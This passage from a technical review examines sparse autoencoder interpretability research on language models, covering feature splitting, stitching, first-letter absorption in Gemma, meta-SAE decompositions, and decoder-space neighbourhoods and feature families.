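| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

Later doublings of dictionary width help less than early ones. This would be expected if new latents cover increasingly rare content, but the amount of training data may also contribute. Every dictionary was trained on the same 300 million tokens, which may be too few for the widest ones.

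At the first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents were novel. Inserting all of them into the 768-latent dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, a little over half of the 18% difference between the two. So much of the larger dictionary's improvement came from content that the smaller one mostly lacked.

### Where the figure of one third comes from

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* states that when a dictionary doubles in width, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent novel concepts, and cites the 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues for this. But the text of that paper doesn't give the figure. It plots the share of reconstruction latents for pairs of widths, and the count it states for a doubling is 657 out of 1,536, or 43%.

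The figure seems to come from the July 2024 post by Bussmann and Leask. They write in the introduction that about 65% of the latents in larger dictionaries resemble those in the smaller one, as identical copies or split versions, and that the other 35% are novel. They present this as a general result, without tying it to one pair of widths.

The post also describes a "Frankenstein" dictionary, which Bussmann and Leask built by collecting novel latents from a series of GPT-2 dictionaries and retraining the decoder. Seven dictionaries with 97,536 latents in total yielded about 40,000 novel ones, or 41%, which is also somewhat higher than a third. The combined dictionary had a lower error than an ordinary dictionary of 98,304 latents, but partly because it uses many more latents at once. A smaller Frankenstein dictionary of 10,485 latents averaged 110 active latents per token, compared with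 44 for an ordinary one of 12,288.

The word "only" in the later paper makes splitting sound more dominant than these numbers imply. The one-third figure is a share of all the latents in the wider dictionary, including those that carry over from the smaller one. If a dictionary grows from N latents to 2N and 35% of the 2N are novel, then 0.7N are novel and 1.3N resemble old ones. Of the N latents that the doubling added, about 70% went to new content and 30% to extra versions of old content. With the 43% novel share from the first GPT-2 doubling, the split is 86% to 14%.

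These are net figures, so more latents could have split if others disappeared. Some of the "novel" latents also come from differences between training runs, since 6% of latents had no close match even between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width.

By the same arithmetic, if old latents averaged 1.3 successors per doubling, each would have about 2.5 after the roughly 3.5 doublings in alive latents between the narrowest and widest Sonnet dictionaries, whereas San Francisco had eleven. Nobody has measured the rate in Sonnet, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a split as large as San Francisco's could be quite unusual even if splitting is common.

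### Latents that are neither clearly new nor clearly old

The two-way division also hides cases in between. In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent in the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary that splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one. The weekday direction appears to lie close to the average of the daily ones. This is a textbook case of splitting, but stitching could still classify the days as novel. If the seven directions all have the same cosine c with one another, each has a cosine of

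√((1 + 6c)/7)

with their average. With c = 0.3, this comes to 0.63, which is below the 0.7 threshold. The narrow dictionary would then have represented all seven days together, while containing less than half of any one day's direction. "Novel" in stitching means that a latent adds a lot to the reconstruction. It needn't mean that the topic is new.

The reverse can happen when a narrow dictionary mixes two topics. Shi and colleagues describe an effect called hedging, in which a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features lowers its error by merging correlated features. Suppose a San Francisco latent also contains an earthquake component, at right angles to its main component and half as long. A wider dictionary's pure earthquake latent would have a cosine of 0.45 with this mixture, so it would count as old at the 0.4 threshold but new at the 0.7 threshold. Neither label is obviously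 right, because the wider dictionary has both added a separate earthquake latent and removed the earthquake component from the San Francisco one.

Much of the evidence from larger models falls into this middle range. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with widths of about 32,000 or 131,000 latents. In a case study at one layer, they started from a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and collected 36 latents with similar directions. Six came from each of two narrow dictionaries trained by different methods, and 24 came from a wide one. Their themes included wars, pandemics, hurricanes and financial crises.

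The wide dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit. The most similar latent in the narrow dictionaries was a general one for historical movements. He et al. take this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features, not just frequent combinations of existing ones. But Brexit is arguably a historical movement, so the Brexit latent could also be the result of the broader latent splitting. They did not test whether the broad latent fired on Brexit, or whether adding the Brexit latent to a narrow dictionary would lower its error.

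Their most useful contribution here is a baseline for cosines. When they drew as many random directions as a dictionary has latents, in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two was only about 0.1. The lowest cosine they report among the 36 latents, 0.28, is far too high for chance but well below both stitching thresholds. GPT-2 has fewer dimensions, but even there the closest of 768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with a given latent, so the "make sure" latent's nearest match, at 0.3, is probably not a coincidence. A latent can therefore be novel in the stitching sense and still be related to something in the old dictionary.

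*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses "novel" differently from Leask and colleagues. The study compares dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings of astronomy and machine learning abstracts. It calls latents "novel" if they differ in meaning from their closest match but fire on some of the same documents, and it treats them as splits. The latents mentioned earlier that have little in common even with their nearest neighbour are closer to what Leask and colleagues mean. The study doesn't report what share of latents are of either kind. It also increased the number of active latents from 16 to 32 to 64 as the dictionaries widened, so width alone may not explain the differences.

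Toy networks avoid some of this ambiguity, because researchers can limit how many features there are to find. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries on small networks that solved three parity puzzles of four bits each. The dictionaries ranged from half to sixteen times the width of the networks' 64-neuron hidden layer. As the dictionaries grew, the measured number of features levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty but kept growing with a very weak one. The paper attributes this continued growth to splitting, since the task had no more meaningful features to find.

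So the balance between new content and splitting depends on both a dictionary's width and how it is trained. The direction of this effect may not carry over to language models. In Gemma Scope, features split more often in the sparser dictionaries.

### What stitching leaves open above a million latents

The widest dictionary that Leask and colleagues stitched has 98,304 latents, less than a tenth as many as the narrowest Sonnet dictionary and less than a hundredth as many as are alive in the widest. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. A workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, also reports novel and reconstruction latents in Pythia-410M, but that model is small too.

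The 43% share of novel latents is hard to extrapolate to million-latent dictionaries. It comes from a dictionary with only as many latents as GPT-2's activation vectors have dimensions, which was probably missing a lot of common content. A dictionary with a million latents already covers most common topics, so more of its growth could come from splitting. But the frequency rule shows that Sonnet's dictionaries kept gaining latents for rarer concepts up to 34 million latents, and language has very many rare concepts, which favors novel latents.

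The insertion test would scale fairly well to Sonnet, though no known study reports using it there. For each latent in the wider dictionary, a researcher needs only the averages of f² and f(d · r) over a sample of text, and one pass through the sample can collect these for every latent. Running the test on the earthquake latents would show how much of their content the 1-million dictionary had missed.

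## Splits that do not nest

Stitching can show that a fine latent repeats content the narrower dictionary already had, but not that the content came from a single broad latent. Several broad latents may each have contributed part of it. A broad latent that survives in the wider dictionary may also no longer activate on some of its original cases because finer latents now cover them. Either outcome makes it harder to use a narrow dictionary to summarize a wide one.

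### What a clean hierarchy requires

Let P be the set of tokens on which a broad latent fires, and let C₁ to Cₙ be the sets for the finer latents that replace it. The split nests if it meets three conditions:

1. Every Cᵢ lies inside P and inside no other broad latent's set, apart from sets that contain all of P. (A latent for spaniels can lie inside both "dog" and "animal".)
2. The sets Cᵢ together cover P.
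3. If the wider dictionary keeps a broad latent, that latent still fires on all of P, including the tokens where a finer latent fires.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define splitting similarly in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The finer sets together roughly equal P and barely overlap, since overlapping latents would be active at once and raise L0. Siblings can overlap without breaking a hierarchy, though, and this definition allows a finer latent to have a second parent.

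Two latents in one Gemma Scope dictionary come close to a clean split. One fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". Every token that starts with the letter belongs to exactly one of these groups, so anyone who wants the broader category can add the two latents.

### The first-letter test

The first-letter task in *A is for Absorption* (NeurIPS 2025) can detect splits and also show whether a broad latent fires on all of its cases. The prompt gives the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and the model must then supply the first letter of another word, such as "dog". Gemma-2-2B usually answers correctly. The Gemma Scope dictionaries decompose the model's activation at the token for the word whose first letter it must supply.

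The reference is a probe, a simple classifier that Chanin and his co-authors trained directly on the activations. It learns one direction for each letter and predicts the letter from how far an activation extends along that direction. They trained it on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder vector was closest to the probe's direction. These 26 latents did not match the probe's average F1 score in any dictionary. In sparse dictionaries they rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, and in dense dictionaries the reverse happened.

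A latent that misses many words might just be one part of a clean split, like the latent for lower-case "l". To find the other parts, the researchers used k-sparse probing, the test described earlier for L and N. They chose the k latents with the largest weights in a penalised probe on all the latents, then trained an ordinary probe on those k alone. They counted a split when adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent added about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01.

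Some words still activate none of a letter's latents, and these are the candidates for absorption. The procedure for finding an absorbing latent has three steps:

1. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent.
2. For each word, estimate how much the model's answer would change if one latent at a time went to zero. The measure of the answer is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.
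3. Count the word as absorbed if zeroing one latent lowers that measure by at least 1.0 more than zeroing any other, and if this latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Throughout, the researchers add the dictionary's reconstruction error back to the activation, so inserting the dictionary doesn't itself change the answer.

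### The word "short"

In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, one latent seems to represent "starts with S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 and fires on most words that begin with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it.

Another latent fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the main latent would.

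When Chanin and his co-authors set the "short" latent to zero, the logit measure fell by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The latent also carries other information about the word, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the S component mattered. When they removed the part of the latent's decoder direction that lies along the probe's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. For this word, then, the model's information about the first letter reaches the answer through a latent that most people would label "short".

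Decoder cosine would be very unlikely to reveal this relationship. The main latent's cosine with the probe is about 0.6, so if the S direction is all the two latents share, their cosine is only about 0.07. Unrelated latents can easily be that similar by chance. The two latents would count as unrelated under the stitching thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, even though one has taken over one of the other's cases.

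### Width, sparsity and the rate of absorption

Absorption became more common as dictionaries grew wider or sparser. Shi and colleagues, reviewing the study in September 2026, put the highest average rates at about 0.35, which would mean that one latent had absorbed the letter for about a third of the words in which the probe could detect it. The rate varied widely between letters and followed no obvious pattern across layers. *A is for Absorption* also reports absorption in smaller sets of dictionaries for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK dictionaries.

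The true rate could be higher, because the procedure doesn't count a word if two latents share the absorbed letter or if the main latent fires weakly, as it did in some toy experiments. It also can't measure absorption from about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changing latents at the word has little effect.

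An editing experiment suggests how much this matters in practice. The researchers tried to make the model give the wrong letter by setting the original letter's latent to zero and raising a different letter's latent to its usual level. This worked better with narrower dictionaries than with wider ones. Some words switched completely and others didn't respond at all, as one would expect if other latents carry the letter for some words. The researchers didn't check whether the unresponsive words were the absorbed ones.

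### Thresholds and false positives

Shi and colleagues accept the "short" experiment as evidence of absorption "for one latent in one dictionary" but are more cautious about the rates. They object that the rates depend on three hand-set thresholds, that the study does not estimate false positives, and that the probe's directions may not match the model's own units. They also note that the tests on trained models cover only first-letter spelling.

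The objection to the thresholds seems the least serious. An appendix to *A is for Absorption* gives a range for each one within which the authors expect similar results:

| Quantity | Threshold | Range | Typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 that counts as a split | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.1 for splits, under 0.01 otherwise |
| Cosine with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 for absorbing latents |
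| Lead over the next latent's effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | more than 5 for "short" |

These ranges come from inspecting cases, and the appendix doesn't report how the rate changes within them. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers recomputed the rates for layers 0 to 3 with a different measure of the model's answer, which compares the correct letter with the highest-scoring incorrect letter instead of the average of the incorrect letters.

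The missing estimate of false positives matters more. The cosine threshold is a weak filter, since activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions and about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The method therefore relies almost entirely on the requirement that one latent has a dominant effect. But that effect may not come from the letter, because setting a word's main latent to zero might make the model lose track of which word it is meant to spell. For "short", the researchers ruled this out by removing the S component, but the procedure used to calculate the absorption rates doesn't include that step. Applying the same check to a random sample of the words counted as absorbed would show how many of them pass.

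The last objection is that the probe reflects a human category. If the model's category is close to "starts with S" but not identical, a latent could represent that category perfectly and still seem to have gaps.

### "Near the start" instead of "starts with"

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. They studied 36 dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B activations, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on about 169,000 tokens from the same task. For each letter or other category, they looked for the latent that fires on the fewest tokens overall but on at least 70% of the category's tokens. They call the set of tokens it fires on the category's node.

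A letter's node matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter. In 55% of them, the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but typically had 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter. The node for "b", for instance, also contained "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens were much more likely than others to have the letter in second place. The authors suggest that the latent represents something like "the letter near the start", but no simple description fitted well. Choosing the latent with the best F1 score instead of the smallest one left the proportion of matches at 5%.

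In a TopK dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the node for "s" missed 682 of the test tokens that begin with the letter. The usual procedure counted 486 of these as absorbed, 306 of those by a single latent. That latent fires on tokens containing "st", such as "stasis" and "STOR". Only 56% of its tokens begin with "s"; the rest include "isStatic" and "RestController". On this evidence, "st" overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a child of it. Where the two overlap, the dictionary uses the more specific latent.

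Across all the dictionaries, Zhang and colleagues identified 7,067 absorbing latents, and none of them lay inside its parent. This is partly expected, because absorption means that the parent doesn't fire on some of the other latent's tokens, and the more tokens it misses, the less it can contain that latent. The more informative finding is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens didn't begin with the parent's letter. Many of these latents represent a word along with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem", which share a meaning but only sometimes a first letter.

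The same study helps separate absorption from other reasons a latent fails to fire. Latents for "b" often missed Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", but the procedure counted only 1 of 84 as absorbed. The study attributes these misses to the model's weak representation of the letter in such words. Overall, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's node missed were absorbed. Across dictionaries, the absorption rate had almost no correlation with the overall miss rate (0.15), but a correlation of 0.95 with misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired. These correlations suggest that the procedure detects something more specific than a failure to fire, although they don't show how many individual cases it gets wrong.

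In TopK dictionaries, the parent often has a positive value before the TopK step but is dropped because other latents have larger values. With 20 active latents per token, the parent's value was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only the child fired, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. However, the parent was rarely close to the cutoff. With 80 or more active latents per token, its median rank on these tokens was between 500 and 2,900.

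### Prefixes with two parents

Zhang and colleagues tested nesting directly on 1,614 pairs of categories in which one contains the other by definition, such as tokens beginning with "tw" and tokens beginning with "t". This gave 58,104 comparisons across the 36 dictionaries, and the smaller category's node lay properly inside the larger one's in only 0.8% of them.

That figure understates how well the dictionaries do. In 39% of comparisons, both categories had the same node, usually because the dictionary had no separate latent for the smaller one. A wider dictionary might include that missing child. The smaller category itself also lay inside the larger one's node in 78–98% of cases, depending on the kind of category.

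Another 29% are better evidence against a tree, because the smaller category had a node that did not lie inside the larger one's. This happens with prefixes because a letter's latent responds to that letter near the start of a token, so a two-letter prefix tends to activate the latents for both letters. Prefixes lay in the node of their first letter 96% of the time and in the node of their second letter 44% of the time. The smallest latent that covers "tw" is often the one for "w", which puts "tw" under "w". When the researchers replaced each prefix with a random set of tokens of the same size from the larger category, the share that failed to nest fell from 27% to 1.4%.

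Meaning-based categories had the same problem. Lists of related words, such as the weekdays, often had their own latents, but in 60% of comparisons those latents lay outside the node of the broader group, such as time. The figure for random subsets was 13%.

Sparsity also affects nesting. As L0 rose, the probability that a parent fired when its child did went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a progression from absorption to nesting to broad latents that also cover unrelated things. Whether a pair of latents nests therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, so reading the hierarchy straight from one dictionary would be a mistake.

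### One fine latent, several coarse ones

Leask and colleagues found latents with several parents by comparing GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths. When they linked latents by decoder cosine similarity for stitching, some fine latents exceeded the threshold with more than one latent in the narrower dictionary. The overall pattern is therefore a network instead of a tree, as in the one-layer study. They illustrate the groups with a diagram linking the 768-latent dictionary to the 1,536-latent one, but do not report what share of fine latents have more than one parent.

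If the coarse directions are at right angles, the cosine threshold limits how many parents a fine latent can have, because the squares of its cosines with them add up to at most 1. At the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7, each link contributes at least 0.49, so a fine latent can have at most two parents, and one with two must be an almost exactly equal mixture of them. An equal mixture of three would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would classify it as novel even if the narrow dictionary could already reconstruct it completely. At the Gemma threshold of 0.4, up to six parents are possible. The count of latents with several parents therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and at 0.7 the method misses most ways of combining features.

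A fine latent linked to two coarse latents isn't always a composition of them. If the coarse latents are near-duplicates, a fine latent close to one is close to both. Leask and colleagues allow for this when they call a latent with two such links an interpolation or a composition. Distinguishing interpolation from composition would require measuring the angle between the coarse latents and, ideally, checking whether they fire on different text.

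Zhang and colleagues used firing patterns to look for latents that stand for combinations of simpler ones. They took 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict. The tokens on which both fired almost never matched the firing set of an existing latent. This is only weak evidence against composition, because a combination latent tends to stop the simpler ones from firing, and they would then fire together too rarely to enter the sample.

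### Taking the Einstein latent apart

To examine composition, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on another dictionary's decoder directions. The meta-SAE represents each decoder direction as a sum of a few simpler directions. They call its latents meta-latents.

The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This is very little data for an autoencoder, so training made 2,000 passes over it. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents and uses about four for each direction, so the average meta-latent contributes to about 85 of the original latents. It explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

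The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into six meta-latents:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

A latent for rugby similarly includes sports, sports leagues, references to Ireland and words starting with R. One for the Android operating system includes mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

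The letters in these lists may be a sign of absorption. The Einstein direction seems to contain some of "starts with E", much as the "short" latent contained some of "starts with S". But this would be absorption only if the dictionary's latent for E did not fire on "Einstein", and the decomposition doesn't show when any latent fires.

Leask and colleagues tested the meta-latents' descriptions by asking GPT-4o-mini to pick a latent's description from five options, given the descriptions of the meta-latents active for it. The model was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The wrong options described random latents, so knowing the rough topic would often have been enough. The test supports the claim that the meta-latents are meaningful, but not that each decomposition is complete.

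Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents' directions closely matched those in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The directions of a narrow dictionary can therefore largely replace the components of a wide one. They conclude that the wide dictionary's latents are compositions of the narrow one's and so are not atomic.

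### Whether a divisible direction means a divisible feature

The decoder directions share structure. If they were random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of their variance, far below 55%. But shared structure can arise without composition. In the earlier weekday example, each day's direction shares a component with the others. A meta-SAE would probably find that component, and it would resemble the narrow dictionary's weekday latent. Yet the weekday latent splits into individual days in the ordinary nested way, with a single parent. The match with a narrow dictionary is therefore compatible with both clean splitting and composition.

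The Einstein example is harder to explain this way, because being German, being a scientist and starting with E aren't levels of one hierarchy. It supports the view that a fine latent's direction can draw on several unrelated broad ones, but it doesn't show whether anything in the direction is specific to Einstein. A famous German scientist associated with astronomy could also be Johannes Kepler, so the distinction has to come from the remaining meta-latents or from the part that the meta-SAE doesn't explain. That part accounts for about 45% of the variance, so it is typically around two thirds as long as the decoder direction. It might be noise or the result of imperfect training, but it might also contain a direction that the model uses only for Einstein.

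Shi and colleagues make a related criticism. They note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights and that the study doesn't test the components through activations or interventions, so it doesn't establish how they relate to the model's own units. They also point out that stitching applies a sharp cutoff to a continuous range of cosine similarities. They don't dispute that sparsity training can produce composed latents.

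This criticism seems right, and a test like the "short" experiment could help address it. A researcher could remove the German component from the Einstein latent's direction and ask the model about Einstein's nationality, his field and the first letter of his name. If only the answer about nationality changed, the component would have a separate role in the model. If the model could still identify Einstein without all six components, the remainder would matter too. Leask and colleagues don't report such a test.

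A meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder, so it is under the same pressure to split and combine latents. A wider one might replace "German" and "science and scientists" with a single meta-latent for German scientists. The count of six parts therefore depends on the meta-SAE's width, and there is no more reason to consider those parts indivisible than the original latent. The experiment is good evidence that the wide dictionary's decoder directions are not its simplest possible components, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a feature for Einstein.

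### Extrapolating to a million latents

None of these measurements comes from a dictionary with a million latents or more:

| Finding | Model | Dictionary width |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first letters | Gemma-2-2B, mainly | about 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Prefixes with two parents | Gemma-2-2B | about 4,000 to 65,000 |
| Published groups with several coarse latents | GPT-2 small | 768 and 1,536 |
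| Einstein decomposition | GPT-2 small | 49,152 |

The narrowest Sonnet dictionary is 16 times as wide as the widest used in the absorption tests, and Leask and colleagues list the lack of very large dictionaries as a limitation. Any claim about absorption or composition in Sonnet or GPT-4 is therefore an extrapolation.

Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries, which suggests there would be more of it at a million latents. But it was less common when more latents were active, and the Sonnet dictionaries may have had an L0 as high as 300, well above the levels at which absorption was most common in Gemma. Nobody knows how to compare L0 between models of such different sizes. For composition, the argument is mostly the theoretical one about sparsity, since no published count shows how the share of composed latents changes with width.

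The absorption test could work on Sonnet with a different task. Someone with access to the model could ask it which city a passage is about, train a probe for San Francisco, and look for passages where no broad San Francisco latent activates and a latent for the bridge provides the answer instead. In Gemma, the causal check stops working about 70% of the way through the model, so it might still work on Sonnet's dictionaries, which are at the halfway point. GPT-4's dictionary is five-sixths of the way through, where the model may already have moved the relevant information to the position of the answer.

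## Neighbourhoods in decoder space and feature families

Many latents are recognisably related even when they don't form a tree, and researchers look for related latents in two main ways. They collect the latents whose decoder directions are closest to a chosen latent's, which make up its neighbourhood. They also collect latents of one dictionary that tend to fire together, often a broad one and several narrower ones, which make up a feature family. The two methods can find different groups because the dictionary is trained for sparsity.

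### From cosines to a picture

To build a neighbourhood, a researcher computes the cosine similarity between the chosen latent's decoder direction and that of every other latent, and keeps the latents with the highest values. This uses only the decoder's weights, so the researcher doesn't need to run any text through the model. Templeton and colleagues explored several neighbourhoods this way, drawing latents from all three Sonnet dictionaries. The widest dictionary contains about three quarters of all the alive latents across the three, so it probably supplies most of a typical neighbourhood.

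The members of a neighbourhood all resemble the latent at its centre, but they needn't resemble one another. Two latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the central latent can be at right angles to each other, since each is about 45 degrees from the centre. Neighbourhoods therefore overlap, and choosing a different centre changes which latents belong.

Decoder directions have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which have to be reduced to two before the directions can be plotted on a plane. The usual tool is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, scaling the strength of the links to the distances typical around that point. It then arranges the points on the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing other points apart.

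Latents that are close in the original space therefore usually end up close in the picture. Other properties of the picture are much less reliable:

- The scaling evens out differences in density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large.
- The width of a gap between clusters comes largely from the pushing and says little about how dissimilar they are.
- The axes have no meaning, and a different number of neighbours or a different random start can rearrange the clusters or break a continuous spread into islands.

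Any two-dimensional plot has to distort some neighbourhoods. In the earlier San Francisco example, each of eleven latents combined a shared direction with a specific part half as long. Every pair of those latents has a cosine of 0.8, so they are all equally far apart. In a plane, at most three points can be equally far apart, and with eleven points the largest distance is at least twice the smallest. The plot would therefore make some pairs of latents look more similar than others, even though all pairs are equally similar.

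### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Latents for the wider region, including Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, were somewhat further away. Latents for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. The bridge is related to these places in different ways. It is in the same city as Alcatraz, but its only obvious similarity to Skye is that both attract tourists.

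The neighbourhood of an immunology latent from the 1-million dictionary has several distinct clusters. One covers weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them. In one direction from this cluster, the latents cover specific illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, and then the organs involved. In another direction, they cover microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, and then techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for legal and social immunity lies well apart from the others.

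That last cluster could be there because Sonnet represents a general idea of protection that covers both antibodies and diplomats, or simply because the same word occurs in both kinds of text. The picture can't show which explanation is right, and UMAP poorly represents wide gaps like the one around this cluster.

The third neighbourhood surrounds a latent for inner conflict, also from the 1-million dictionary. It has no clean clusters, but its regions have different themes. Latents for balancing trade-offs are near latents for opposing principles and legal conflict, and both are relatively far from latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

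These descriptions rest on no measurements except the cosines used to choose which latents to examine. Templeton and colleagues found the themes by inspection and report no cosines for the latents they name. They conclude that distance between decoder directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". The basic claim that close latents are often related seems safe to me, because latents for so many San Francisco sites are unlikely to be near the bridge latent by chance. The claim that relatedness decreases gradually with distance is weaker, since it rests on chosen examples and nobody rated how related the latents were without knowing their distances. The contrast between the clusters around immunology and the lack of them around inner conflict is the least certain, because the layout can create or hide clusters.

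### One theme in two regions, and a region with no theme

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give examples of how a UMAP plot can mislead. They trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 small. Ordinary dictionaries were trained to reconstruct activations, prediction-only dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions, and downstream dictionaries to preserve both the predictions and the model's activations in later layers. They then plotted the latents of an ordinary dictionary and a downstream one together using UMAP and examined regions that stood out.

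One region contained latents that fire at the end of a sentence or paragraph and promote words such as "Moreover" and "However". Some were quite specific, such as one that fired on full stops in baking recipes, where the next sentence might begin with "Then" or "Afterwards". A separate region contained similar latents, and the researchers couldn't tell from the activating text how the two regions differed. The region with the recipe latent had 67 latents from the ordinary dictionary and 3 from the downstream one, while the other had 8 and 19, so the separation may partly reflect how the dictionaries were trained.

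At a later layer they found the opposite problem, a region of 595 latents with no obvious shared theme. All but two came from the ordinary dictionary. The latents' decoder directions did all point partly away from the direction in which GPT-2's activations vary most. That direction mainly distinguishes the first token of a passage from the rest.

To test whether the model uses this direction elsewhere, Braun and colleagues replaced each later token's component along it with the component from an unrelated text. The model's predictions barely changed. The same replacement along each of the next 29 directions of greatest variation changed them more. So a large group of neighbouring latents had formed around a part of the activation that the model hardly uses.

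Braun and colleagues also measured how crowded the dictionaries were by taking the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At the layer they studied most closely, the average was 0.04 higher in the ordinary dictionary than in the downstream one, and 0.166 higher than in the prediction-only one. They used this as a rough measure of splitting, and some latents support that interpretation. The ordinary dictionary had separate latents for "goes by", "led by" and "step-by-step", while the downstream dictionary's latents in the same region fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Some of the crowding in the ordinary dictionary may therefore come from distinctions that matter little to the model's output.

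### Building a family from co-firing

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced feature families as groups within a single dictionary. One family in its astronomy dictionary concerns machine learning, and includes latents for deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. The dictionaries decompose embeddings of paper abstracts, so a latent either fires on an abstract as a whole or doesn't. The algorithm works as follows:

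1. Keep only the latents that a language model can describe well. Predictions made from the description must reach an F1 score of at least 0.8 and a correlation of at least 0.8 with the latent's actual firing.
2. For each pair of latents i and j, count the abstracts on which both fire, Cᵢⱼ. Divide by the number on which i fires, fᵢ, and discard values below 0.1.
3. Treat the remaining values as links and build a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
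4. Point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. The more frequent latent is the parent.
5. Start from each latent that has no parent and follow the links downwards. All the latents reached this way form a family.
6. Remove the parents and repeat steps 3 to 5, for three rounds in total, to find smaller or overlapping families. Merge duplicates, meaning families whose shared members make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

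Step 2 gives two values for each pair. Suppose a parent fires on 1,000 abstracts, a child on 50, and both on 45. Dividing 45 by the child's count gives 0.9, but dividing it by the parent's gives 0.045, which is below the cutoff. A spanning tree needs a single strength for each link, and the published description doesn't specify how to choose between the two. Using the smaller value would remove many of the clearest parent–child pairs.

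Step 4 uses only firing frequency to decide which latent is the parent. A latent for telescopes might fire more often than one for calibration. If the two often fired together, the algorithm would make the telescope latent the parent, even though calibration isn't a kind of telescope.

Step 3 can also remove links between latents and their true parents. If three latents are all linked to one another, the tree drops the weakest of the three links. For example, a latent for "the" in physics might be linked to a general physics latent and a general latent for "the", which also fire together. The tree would drop one of these links, and it could be the one to a true parent. Later rounds may recover some of these relationships, but only after removing other parents.

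### How well the families hold together

The study scored the families by having GPT-4o write one description for each family and use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family's latents. It also computed a parent–child ratio, which compares how often children fire with their parent and how often they fire with one another:

| Abstracts | Dictionary width | F1 of family description | Parent–child ratio | Latents in a clean family |
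|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 0.86 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 0.86 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 0.80 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 0.73 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 0.73 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 41% |

A family is clean if its shared description scores at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation. Most latents don't belong to a clean family. Families typically have five to seven members, and the low-scoring ones seem to be mostly spurious, with no short description that fits them.

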